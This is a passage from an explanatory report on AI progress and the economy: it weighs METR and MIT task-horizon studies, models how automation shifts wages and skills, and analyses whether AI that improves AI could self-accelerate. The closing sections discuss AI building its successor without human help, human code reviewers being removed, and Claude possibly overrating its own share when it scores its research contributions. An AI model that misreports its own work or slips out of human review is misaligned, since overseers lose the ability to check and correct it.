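Other critics doubt that the fitted curve describes the data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. Such a sharp drop would be an extreme case of a crashing wave, but it rests on just 14 samples. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. If GPT-5's true 80% horizon were ten times shorter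 than METR's estimate, its slope would be about −0.8 and the transition would take six years, which is still much shorter than MIT's figure.

### What the MIT tasks leave out

Mertens and colleagues had to simplify the work so that thousands of people could judge it. Each example contained all the information needed for an answer. The models could not open files, use software or ask questions, and they had to answer in at most 700 words. In real work, much of the difficulty of a long task is finding out what is wanted, collecting the facts and keeping the parts consistent.

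One of the longest examples is a request for a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, which is estimated to take a person a week. The person would presumably spend most of that week talking to supervisors, checking budgets and revising drafts, but the model only has to write a short description from facts in the prompt. That is hardly more work for the model than a task that takes a person an hour. If this example is typical, success rates will fall only slightly as human working time increases, regardless of how well AI can do a week's work on its own. The researchers note that the word limit could instead have made long tasks look harder and so steepened the slope. They doubt it had much effect, since 84% of the answers were shorter than 600 words.

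The workers' time estimates are another weakness. Nobody timed the work, and most workers gave their estimate after reading the models' answers. Random errors in the durations flatten the curve, because they mix long tasks with short ones. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to reduce a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, and consider this implausible. But individual working times do vary by that much. In one METR experiment, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in software as its maintainers did. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, the slope would not change, so only the variation between workers matters. Errors in duration therefore probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

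Errors in the ratings have a similar effect. If workers misjudged one answer in five, in either direction, a true success rate of 90% would appear as 74%, and one of 10% as 26%. This would cut the distance between them in log-odds by about half. It would also reduce the measured yearly progress, making the transition look slower than it is. The researchers excluded and replaced 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and other problems. That should have removed the worst ratings, although honest workers can also disagree about what a manager would accept. But even an error rate of one in five would explain only a twofold difference in slope, and the gap is at least fourfold.

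The study used only text-only examples of tasks that GPT-4 had already classified as ones AI could help with, so the 88–97% projected for 2030 is a share of those tasks, not of all human work. The study also includes no models from after August 2025, so its results could not reflect the faster progress that METR has found inside Anthropic since October 2025.

### Why the two datasets disagree

The most likely explanation is that mistakes do more damage in METR's tasks. There an AI has to write a program that works or find a particular bug, so errors compound as tasks get longer, whereas a training plan with one weak paragraph can still earn a 7. Mertens and colleagues show that a model in which a task fails at the first fatal mistake produces a logistic curve, and that the curve is steeper when longer tasks contain more steps that depend on each other. They also checked whether METR's very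 short tasks were responsible for the steep slope, but removing them only changed it from −1.08 to −0.99.

A flat slope could mean that all the tasks are about equally hard for AI. It could also mean that they differ greatly in difficulty, but that the differences depend on something nobody measured and have little to do with how long people take. The study does not rule out this second explanation, and Nguyen and Fithian make the same point about time horizons in general. Human time predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but it predicted poorly when METR tried the method on questions about videos, and it also predicts poorly on MIT's tasks.

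The distinction matters for the claim that AI will not take workers by surprise. If AI mastered each task abruptly, but mastered different tasks at different times over a decade, the average success rate for tasks of any given length would still rise slowly and smoothly, as in the MIT study. A worker who did many of these tasks would lose them gradually, but one who specialised in a single task would see no change for years and then lose it suddenly.

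METR's repeated attempts at each task provide some evidence of this pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of attempts, the AI either succeeded every time or failed every time. If the attempts were independent and had the success rates METR's curves predict, the figure would be about 60%. An AI that succeeds on half of the tasks of a given length therefore tends to succeed consistently at some and fail consistently at others, and AIs may go from failing a particular task to succeeding at it faster than even the single-model slopes suggest.

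The MIT data can't show whether everyday tasks behave the same way, since each model answered an example only once and one worker judged the answer. If a model gave ten answers to the same example and several workers rated each, researchers could separate tasks the model does unreliably from those it has or hasn't mastered. They could also see how often workers disagree about the same answer. With enough ratings, they could draw the chart Nguyen and Fithian recommend, which plots each task's difficulty for AI against human time. Widely scattered points around a flat line would mean that duration is the wrong measure, while tightly clustered points would support the rising tide.

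Researchers could test the other explanations by changing one feature of the tasks at a time. They could time people on a sample of the MIT tasks, give the models files and tools, and ask for the whole training programme instead of a description of it. If the slope became as steep as METR's, the flat curve would have come from the format of the survey. If the curve stayed flat, ordinary office work would differ from software engineering.

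Testing newer models would be a quicker check. If the MIT trend has held, a leading model released in January 2027 should succeed on about 81% of the 1.5-hour tasks. If success on those tasks has instead risen as fast as on METR's tasks, with slopes between −1.8 and −2.3, the model should succeed on 96–98%, provided that the workers agree with one another often enough for any model to score that high.

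## How quickly skills and jobs lose their value

The workers in the MIT study judged whether an AI's answer was good enough to use. Before employers stop paying for the skill behind such an answer, the AI also has to cost less than the person, and firms have to adopt it. Firms usually have to rearrange jobs around it, too, before hiring and wages change. Each step can take years, and a skill can gain value for a while before losing it.

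### When a machine costs less than a person

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how much work has already passed the cost threshold. They chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs are better understood than those of other AI. From the O*NET database they picked 414 tasks in US businesses that such software might do, such as checking that a tray contains the right items. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a replacement would have to be, then estimated what it would cost to build, train and run a system of that accuracy for five years. A task is worth automating if that total is less than what the firm pays people to do it.

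The study's example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save $14,400 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, five years of savings are worth about $65,000 today, and a vision system to do the checks costs far more. If the system cost $1 million, a bakery would need about 76 bakers to break even, or 38 if it cost half as much. Large employers therefore automate first, and smaller ones follow as costs fall. Automatic telephone exchanges spread the same way, because at first they were profitable only in the larger markets.

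Svanberg and colleagues found that firms would profit from automating only 23% of vision work, measured by what they pay workers to do it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* attributes this to last-mile costs, the expense of adapting a general model to a firm's particular job. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. But if suppliers sold one system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the 23% could rise to as much as 88%. A change in how companies sell AI could therefore expand profitable automation as much as years of technical progress.

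Brookings also reports that costs have to fall exponentially for the share of tasks worth automating to rise linearly, because tasks differ enormously in value. Some would not justify a $1,000 system, while others would justify one costing $100 million. Suppose tasks were spread evenly between those two amounts on a logarithmic scale. If costs halved every year, another 6% of the tasks would become worth automating each year, and it would take about 17 years to cover the whole range. It would take five years if costs fell tenfold a year, and 46 years if they fell 22% a year, the rate Svanberg and colleagues assumed for computing costs.

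The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year, which is closer to the fast case. But firms also pay for data and engineers' time, which get cheaper much more slowly, so the total cost will increasingly depend on them.

Firms can also use AI for part of a task and keep people for the rest. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that do this by choosing how accurate a system to buy. In this model, firms would automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, and most of the saving comes from AI doing part of a task.

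Partial automation is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost the most. Suppose halving the error rate takes four times as much training data, and a person handles the cases the system gets wrong. If $10,000 of data brings errors down to 10%, the system takes over 90% of the work. Getting errors down to 1% would cost another $990,000 and automate only another 9% of the work. Li and colleagues therefore expect partial automation to last in many tasks rather than give way to full automation.

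These estimates probably understate how fast language models can spread, because they mostly assume that each firm builds its own system. An employee can give a chatbot a new writing task just by describing it, so adapting the model to that task may cost almost nothing. Adapting it costs more when the AI needs access to a company's records, has to work with its software, or must meet a standard that someone has to check.

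Older figures on adoption fit the cost model. In the Census Bureau data that McElheran and colleagues analysed, fewer than 6% of US firms used AI, but those firms employed 18% of workers, as Brookings notes. The data predate chatbots, so they are better evidence that large firms adopt AI first than evidence of how many firms use it now.

### Bottleneck tasks

Most jobs consist of many tasks. A bottleneck task is one that AI cannot yet do and that limits the output of the whole job. Suppose AI makes 90% of a job ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 19 hours, 10 for the part AI can't help with and 9 for the rest. Output per hour rises to about 5.3 times what it was.

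| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Output if that part is 10 times faster | Output if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 100× |
| 100% | 10× | no limit |

In the 90% case, the worker spends more than half the day on what used to be a tenth of the job, so skill at that remaining part matters much more. The number of jobs depends on demand. The firm needs only 19% of its workers if customers buy the same amount as before, but all of them if lower prices lead customers to buy 5.3 times as much. Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of bank tellers, whose work was reorganised while demand for it grew after cash machines spread.

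In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a stricter version, the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model multiplies the qualities of all the tasks together, so one badly done task spoils the product. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add that a worker who hands some tasks to a machine has more time for the others.

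In a simplified example, a job has two tasks, the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. A worker who spends half the day on each task produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose a machine can do the first task at quality 0.3, which is worse than the worker's 0.5. The firm should still use it, because the worker can then spend the whole day on the second task, and output rises to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. If the machine improves to 0.9, output rises to 0.9. Output would be zero without the worker, so the worker's contribution has grown from 0.25 to 0.9 even though a machine now does half the job.

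Then the machine learns the second task. Once it does that task at quality 0.5, the firm can produce 0.45 without the worker, who adds only another 0.45. At quality 0.9 the worker adds 0.09, and at quality 1 the worker adds nothing. The skill more than triples in value and then loses all of it in the time the machine takes to master one task. On METR's software tasks, AI goes from 10% success to 90% in roughly two to four years. Economic Innovation Group similarly argues that wages become harder to predict as full automation becomes credible, because the worker contributes more while the employer's alternative also improves.

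The example also shows why adoption can be sudden. At quality 0.24 the machine isn't worth using for the first task, but at 0.26 it does the whole task. An improvement too small to notice on a test changes half of the worker's day. Gans and Goldfarb find that even when machines improve smoothly, firms may have to automate several tasks together or none at all. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, the usual indices of AI exposure, which add up the risk to each task, overstate how many workers AI will displace. According to Li and colleagues' summary, a 2025 study by Hampole and colleagues found some support for this in data from firms. Higher average exposure reduced demand for labour, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks could raise it, because workers moved to their other tasks.

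Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply a milder form of the idea to the whole economy. In their weak-link model, every task is essential, and having more of one makes up only partly for having less of another. In one simple case of the model, total output Y depends on the output of the separate tasks as follows:

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ + …

If ten tasks start out equal and nine of them become ten times as productive, Y rises 5.3-fold, the same result as for the single job.

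Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, because weak links soon limited the gains from improving machines on the old ones. The figure is rough, since Jones and Tonetti identified the automated tasks by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic".

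Another of their results explains why displaced workers may see little benefit at first. A firm replaces a person when a machine becomes just as cheap, so the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, as the machine's cost falls further below the person's. The worker's loss comes at the switch, before most of that gain.

Some weak links may last a long time. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

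### Which tasks the machine takes

Automation can raise or lower pay, depending partly on whether it removes the easy or the hard part of a job. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that computers changed greatly.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
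| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over mostly simple bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them problems that require specialised knowledge. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so employment fell by about a third while pay rose by 39%. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more expert work, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking. More people could do the job, so employment nearly tripled and pay fell by 13%. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example. Satellite navigation meant they no longer needed to know the streets, so many more people became drivers, at lower pay.

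To test this beyond a few cases, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare, field-specific words. Across 303 occupations, losing expert tasks was associated with lower relative wages and higher employment, while losing simple tasks was associated with higher relative wages and lower employment.

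The pattern does not prove the explanation. As the two economists acknowledge, the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk could handle more accounts and firms didn't need more bookkeeping. The framework also assumes that people must still do the remaining tasks. If AI takes over the simple half of a job this year and the expert half three years later, the rise in pay will be brief.

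These changes were also slow. The number of accounting clerks shrank by about 1% a year, a pace that employers can mostly handle by not replacing people who leave.

### Wages across the whole economy

A person whose job disappears can look for another, but that helps less if machines are taking over most jobs at once. Korinek and Suh (2024) model this case in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the limit of what machines can do rises exponentially. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below the limit.

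Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises wages, but it also leaves more workers competing for fewer tasks. The model starts with machines able to do 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of output. The table, derived from the model's formulas, shows what happens if automation advances while the amount of capital (machines, buildings and so on) stays the same.

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
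|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 100 |
| 70% | 119 | 83 |
| 75% | 127 | 65 |
| 80% | 131 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 |

Output rises by nearly a third while wages fall by almost two-thirds, and wages stop falling before machines can do everything. Once machines can do 82% of tasks, the 18% that still require people are too few to occupy all the workers. Some workers then have to compete with machines on tasks that both can do, which pulls everyone's wage down to what a machine doing the same work would earn.

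If investment doubled the amount of capital, wages would not reach the floor until machines could do 90% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how quickly automation advances relative to investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios.

If machines gain the ability to do 1% of the remaining tasks each year, investment keeps up with automation and wages rise indefinitely. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If machines can do everything after only five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, machines take over many tasks in an early burst, but the difficult ones that remain take much longer. Wages collapse about as quickly as in the five-year scenario, but start to recover around year nine, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

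The timing follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. The model assumes that firms automate a task as soon as machines can do it, with no last-mile costs, and that all workers are alike and can move to any remaining task. When Korinek and Suh drop the assumption that workers are alike, a shrinking group earns more and more while most people's skills lose their value. They also consider jobs that society may reserve for people, such as priest or judge. With enough of these jobs, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything.

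Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* reports milder effects on wages. Wages do not collapse overall even in its most extreme scenario, in which the economy is 32% larger by 2030. Employment shifts from cognitive occupations, where wages grow more slowly than they would without AI, to other occupations, where they grow faster. People with purely cognitive skills could still fall behind for years.

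### Evidence from freelance work

Freelance markets should react early to AI because freelancers have no long-term contracts to slow the adjustment. *AI and Jobs* (2023) proposes that every occupation has an "inflection point" (unrelated to the one on an S-curve). Better AI helps the people in an occupation until it reaches this point, after which each improvement makes them worse off. The paper argues that AI had passed the point in translation but not in web development. It found that after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, translators on a large freelance platform won fewer jobs and earned less, while web developers gained.

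This is the clearest example of one AI release affecting two skills in opposite ways, but the paper acknowledges that its data come from one platform and that the theory can't predict where the turning point lies. A worker in another occupation could learn from the paper that a turning point probably exists, but not how close it is.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) also uses ChatGPT's release to compare jobs with more and less exposure to language models. It notes that freelancers may work less when conditions worsen, which would ease competition among those who stay. Research summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that this was not enough to protect writers and translators, because jobs declined faster than the number of active freelancers did. Some freelancers adapted by offering services that complement AI.

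Early measured losses were modest. In another study from the review, freelancers in exposed writing services had 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less after ChatGPT appeared, which works out to about 3% less per job. Highly rated freelancers also lost work, although not all of those results were statistically significant. These figures cover a short period when models were much weaker than today's.

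### Young workers and the 19% gap

The largest set of evidence on ordinary employees comes from ADP, the biggest payroll company in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on millions of workers up to June 2026 and finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025, and experienced workers have no comparable gap.

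The 19% is the gap between two groups and does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%. If it had grown by 25%, employment in the exposed occupations would have barely changed.

There are several explanations besides AI for the fall in junior hiring. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google pointed to interest rates and other critics to the technology sector. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks remote work is a more likely cause. He says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment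 among young workers. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, although they are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

The last point is evidence against AI being the main cause of youth unemployment, but it hardly casts doubt on the 19% gap. Young people could be shut out of exposed occupations and find work in others, which would change where they work without changing how many are unemployed.

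Deming's point about timing is harder to answer, because ChatGPT can't have caused a decline that began before it existed. But the point applies only to the start of the decline. Remote work could explain the whole gap only if its effect kept growing until June 2026. The two explanations are hard to separate because much of the work that language models can do is computer work that can also be done from home. Researchers could try to separate them by comparing exposed jobs that require people to be on site with exposed jobs that don't.

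SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, reports that employment of older workers in the same exposed occupations stayed fairly stable or grew. A fall in demand for a whole occupation should affect older workers too. However, employers in any downturn tend to stop hiring before they dismiss people, which also hurts young workers most.

If AI is responsible, Autor and Thompson's framework offers a reason. Beginners do much of the simpler work, so when AI takes it over, the remaining work requires experience they don't have. Pay for experienced workers in these occupations should then rise. If it fell instead, AI would be replacing their expertise too.

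AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but the evidence so far doesn't show how large a part. The evidence also suggests that a skill can lose its value for people trying to enter an occupation years before it does for people already in it.

### Skills that become outdated quickly

Some skills are valuable only while a tool has certain weaknesses. In 2023 people put a lot of effort into learning how to word prompts, because the right wording could get much better results from a language model. Within a couple of years, models understood ordinary requests well enough that this skill had little value.

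Some of the skill survived, though. Korinek and Suh divide prompt writing into tasks such as defining the desired result, writing a first request, evaluating the output and deciding whether to try again. People did all of these long before language models existed. Knowing what a good answer looks like stayed useful even after knowing which phrases a particular model responds to became useless. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, show a similar pattern. People in other professions succeed at coding tasks about as often as software engineers do, and users get more from the agent when they know the subject they are working on.

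Technical skills also dated quickly before generative AI. In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), Deming and Kadeem Noray used job advertisements to measure how fast employers' skill requirements were changing. They found that graduates in applied subjects such as computer science and engineering start with a large pay advantage, which falls by more than half in their first ten years of work. Experience normally raises pay, but in fast-changing fields some of what people learned is no longer in demand.

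That is a useful baseline for claims about AI. An advantage that halves in ten years shrinks by about 7% a year. Graduates in these fields have usually coped by learning new skills or moving to occupations that change more slowly. If AI cut the halving time to three years, the advantage would shrink by about 21% a year, and a four-year degree would lose more than half its advantage between enrolment and graduation.

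### Which skills are most at risk

The skills most likely to lose their value within a few years are those used for work that customers buy separately and can check easily, such as routine translation, short standard texts and simple programming jobs. Adapting AI to such work costs little, no other task in the job acts as a bottleneck, and no employment contract delays the change. Once AI does the work well enough, it soon costs much less than a person. Demand may grow as the work gets cheaper, but workers benefit only if customers still need them for some of it.

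Skills that form part of a larger job should keep their value longer. A firm can't stop paying for an accountant's arithmetic while it still needs the accountant to question a client about a suspicious invoice. But it can hire fewer accountants, or stop hiring beginners who mainly did the arithmetic. How much it cuts hiring depends on whether demand for its services grows as fast as its workers' productivity.

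Local conditions can slow the change further. A small firm may never do enough of a task to justify adapting a system to it. An AI service sold to the whole industry could quickly remove that obstacle, since one supplier would pay for the adaptation. Work that depends on undocumented knowledge or a physical presence requires more than a capable language model, and where mistakes have serious consequences, someone has to check the output.

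Past wages are a poor guide to how safe a skill is. Pay for a bottleneck skill can rise for years because AI does the rest of the job, as in the two-task example, and the rise stops only when AI starts to master that skill too. A student choosing a profession would learn more by asking which of the profession's tasks AI still fails at, and how quickly AI is improving at them.

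## Whether AI that improves AI could tip progress into faster growth

How quickly AI masters new tasks has so far depended mostly on how many researchers companies employ and how many chips they buy. As AI takes over more of the research, that speed will depend more on AI itself. Progress could then reach a tipping point through feedback, with each advance bringing the next one sooner.

People usually call this process recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. According to a note two researchers wrote for METR (2026), some use the term for any contribution AI makes to better AI, some only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself without people. Their paper with seven other economists, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), avoids the term despite its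 title. It asks whether AI could cause a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if nobody added researchers, chips or other outside inputs.

### One loop, three kinds of growth

A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given result, and let R be all the research anyone has done on it so far:

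S = Rʳ

The exponent r is the return to research. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, at a speed proportional to S. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AI is also twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table gives the results in months if the first doubling takes a year.

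| Doubling | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| All five together | 372 | 60 | 34 |

Growth is linear when r is 0.5, even though AI does all the research, and exponential when r is 1. When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the formula reaches infinity after 41 months, though real software would level off first.

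The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In this model, the explosion follows only if r is greater than 1. If r is smaller, progress will slow down even if AI takes over the whole research process.

### The chain reaction

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this threshold to nuclear fission. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After 1,000 generations, a factor of 0.99 leaves only about one neutron in 23,000, while a factor of 1.01 increases the number of neutrons about 21,000-fold. The physics is the same in both cases, and a little extra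 uranium is enough to raise the factor from 0.99 to 1.01.

The comparison shows how a small, smooth improvement could change the outcome completely, but it is less helpful for judging speed. A thousand generations of neutrons pass in a fraction of a second, while a generation of AI models takes months. If the first doubling of software quality takes a year, ten doublings take 14.5 years when r is 0.9, ten years when it is 1 and 7.7 years when it is 1.1. These differences matter, but for several years progress just above the threshold would look much like progress just below it.

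Feedback can speed up progress even below the threshold. If an outside source keeps adding neutrons to uranium with a multiplication factor of 0.5, each added neutron leads on average to half a neutron in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on. Counting the original, the total is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2 neutrons for each one the source supplied. Companies similarly add people and chips to AI research every year. A feedback strength of 0.5 would therefore eventually double the pace of software progress without making the acceleration self-sustaining, so a doubled pace is not enough to show that AI has crossed the threshold.

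### How strong the feedback is

In practice, people still do part of the research, and better software doesn't speed up the rest in exact proportion. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers: the return to research, r; the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability improves; and the amount by which capability improves when software becomes more efficient. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

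When progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have been tripling every year, which makes r about 1. But the estimates they list for efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1, which covers nearly the whole range of the table.

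Two earlier studies, by Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, looked at the narrower question of whether software progress speeds up on its own when the number of researchers stays the same. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both suggest that it does not, so an acceleration would require AI to add to the research effort.

To link software to capability, the economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across past models, doubling the training compute was associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. Under that assumption, if r is 1, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining when each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

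The feedback strength is hard to measure, but the economists make a rough estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of about 0.56. The economists conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

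The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would average only 4% per point over the 16 points, though the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the threshold.

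The uncertainty about r matters even more. If r were 2.1, research effort would have to rise by only 7% per point, and by this estimate AI would already have crossed the threshold. If r were 0.4, effort would have to rise by almost 40% per point. The calculation is more useful for showing what researchers need to measure than for deciding whether AI has crossed the threshold.

### Why the threshold might be near

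The main reason to expect a tipping point soon is that AI's part in research is growing quickly. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, most of it AI. By August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were already doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

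AI may also be getting better at deciding what to work on, which people often expect to be the last human contribution. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark compared Claude's research decisions with those of Anthropic's staff. Claude models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This too is a company's measurement of its own product. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without help.

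*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* adds an argument from evolution. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and gradually grew to be three or four times larger, yet only humans have gone to the Moon. If gradual growth led to such a large difference once, it could do so again in AI, and nobody knows where the threshold is. The same page notes that AI models grew about a thousandfold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, if an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is right. So a fourfold increase in size isn't enough by itself to produce such a difference. The argument is also more about a capability jump than about feedback, since human brains did not grow by redesigning themselves.

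In a second loop, better AI earns more revenue, which companies spend on more chips for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies. The revenue loop adds to the software loop, so their combined feedback could cross the threshold of 1 even if software feedback alone stayed below it. But the revenue loop is slower, because companies have to build data centres, and it is subject to the limits on chips and capital that could slow compute growth around the end of the decade.

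### What could weaken the feedback

An AI that thinks of ideas ten times faster still needs chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. If experiments are the slow step, faster thinking mostly adds to the ideas waiting to be tested. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power with more labour, but their results were inconclusive. That is a problem both for the case for a fast acceleration, which assumes that this substitution is easy, and for the case against, which assumes that it is hard.

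Gundlach and colleagues' work on the transformer suggests that some software improvements may be useless without bigger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute increases. However, developers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. If chips became the constraint, AI researchers could look for methods that don't need more chips.

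Easy discoveries may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The Decoder reports METR's very uncertain estimate that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

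If AI speeds up only some parts of development, the faster growth may soon end. For example, programs that run calculations on a chip might use half of its capacity. An AI could quickly double their efficiency, but they would then be using the chip's full capacity, so nobody could double it again. The parts of development that AI can't improve would then limit overall progress.

People are one of these bottlenecks. The Decoder reports that reviewing the code Claude writes has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If AI could take over the reviewing too, this would not count against a lasting acceleration, and companies have a strong incentive to let it. But mistakes would then be harder to catch, so a company might keep human reviewers even if it could go faster without them.

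Another possibility is that AI improves rapidly only at AI research and other work that a computer can check, which Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration. Laboratories' doubling times could shrink while AI improved slowly at law, management or caring for patients. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* gives a reason to expect this. To get good at solving problems, an AI needs problems to learn from, and these come only from slow interaction with the real world. An automated laboratory can't speed up a two-year building project to learn from it. A narrow acceleration could still spread to other work if the AI discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

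### Evidence from inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none had reached AL5.

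Anthropic reported these figures about its own work and used Claude to produce them. It took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, including Slack messages, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model chose the level. If Claude overrates its own part, the share is too high, but that bias would not easily explain the rise unless it also grew.

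The index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff would finish their work about 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people have to supervise it.

Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the company's median researcher spent close to zero a day on agents in February 2026, about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures show that the company finds agents worth paying for, but they don't measure what the agents discovered.

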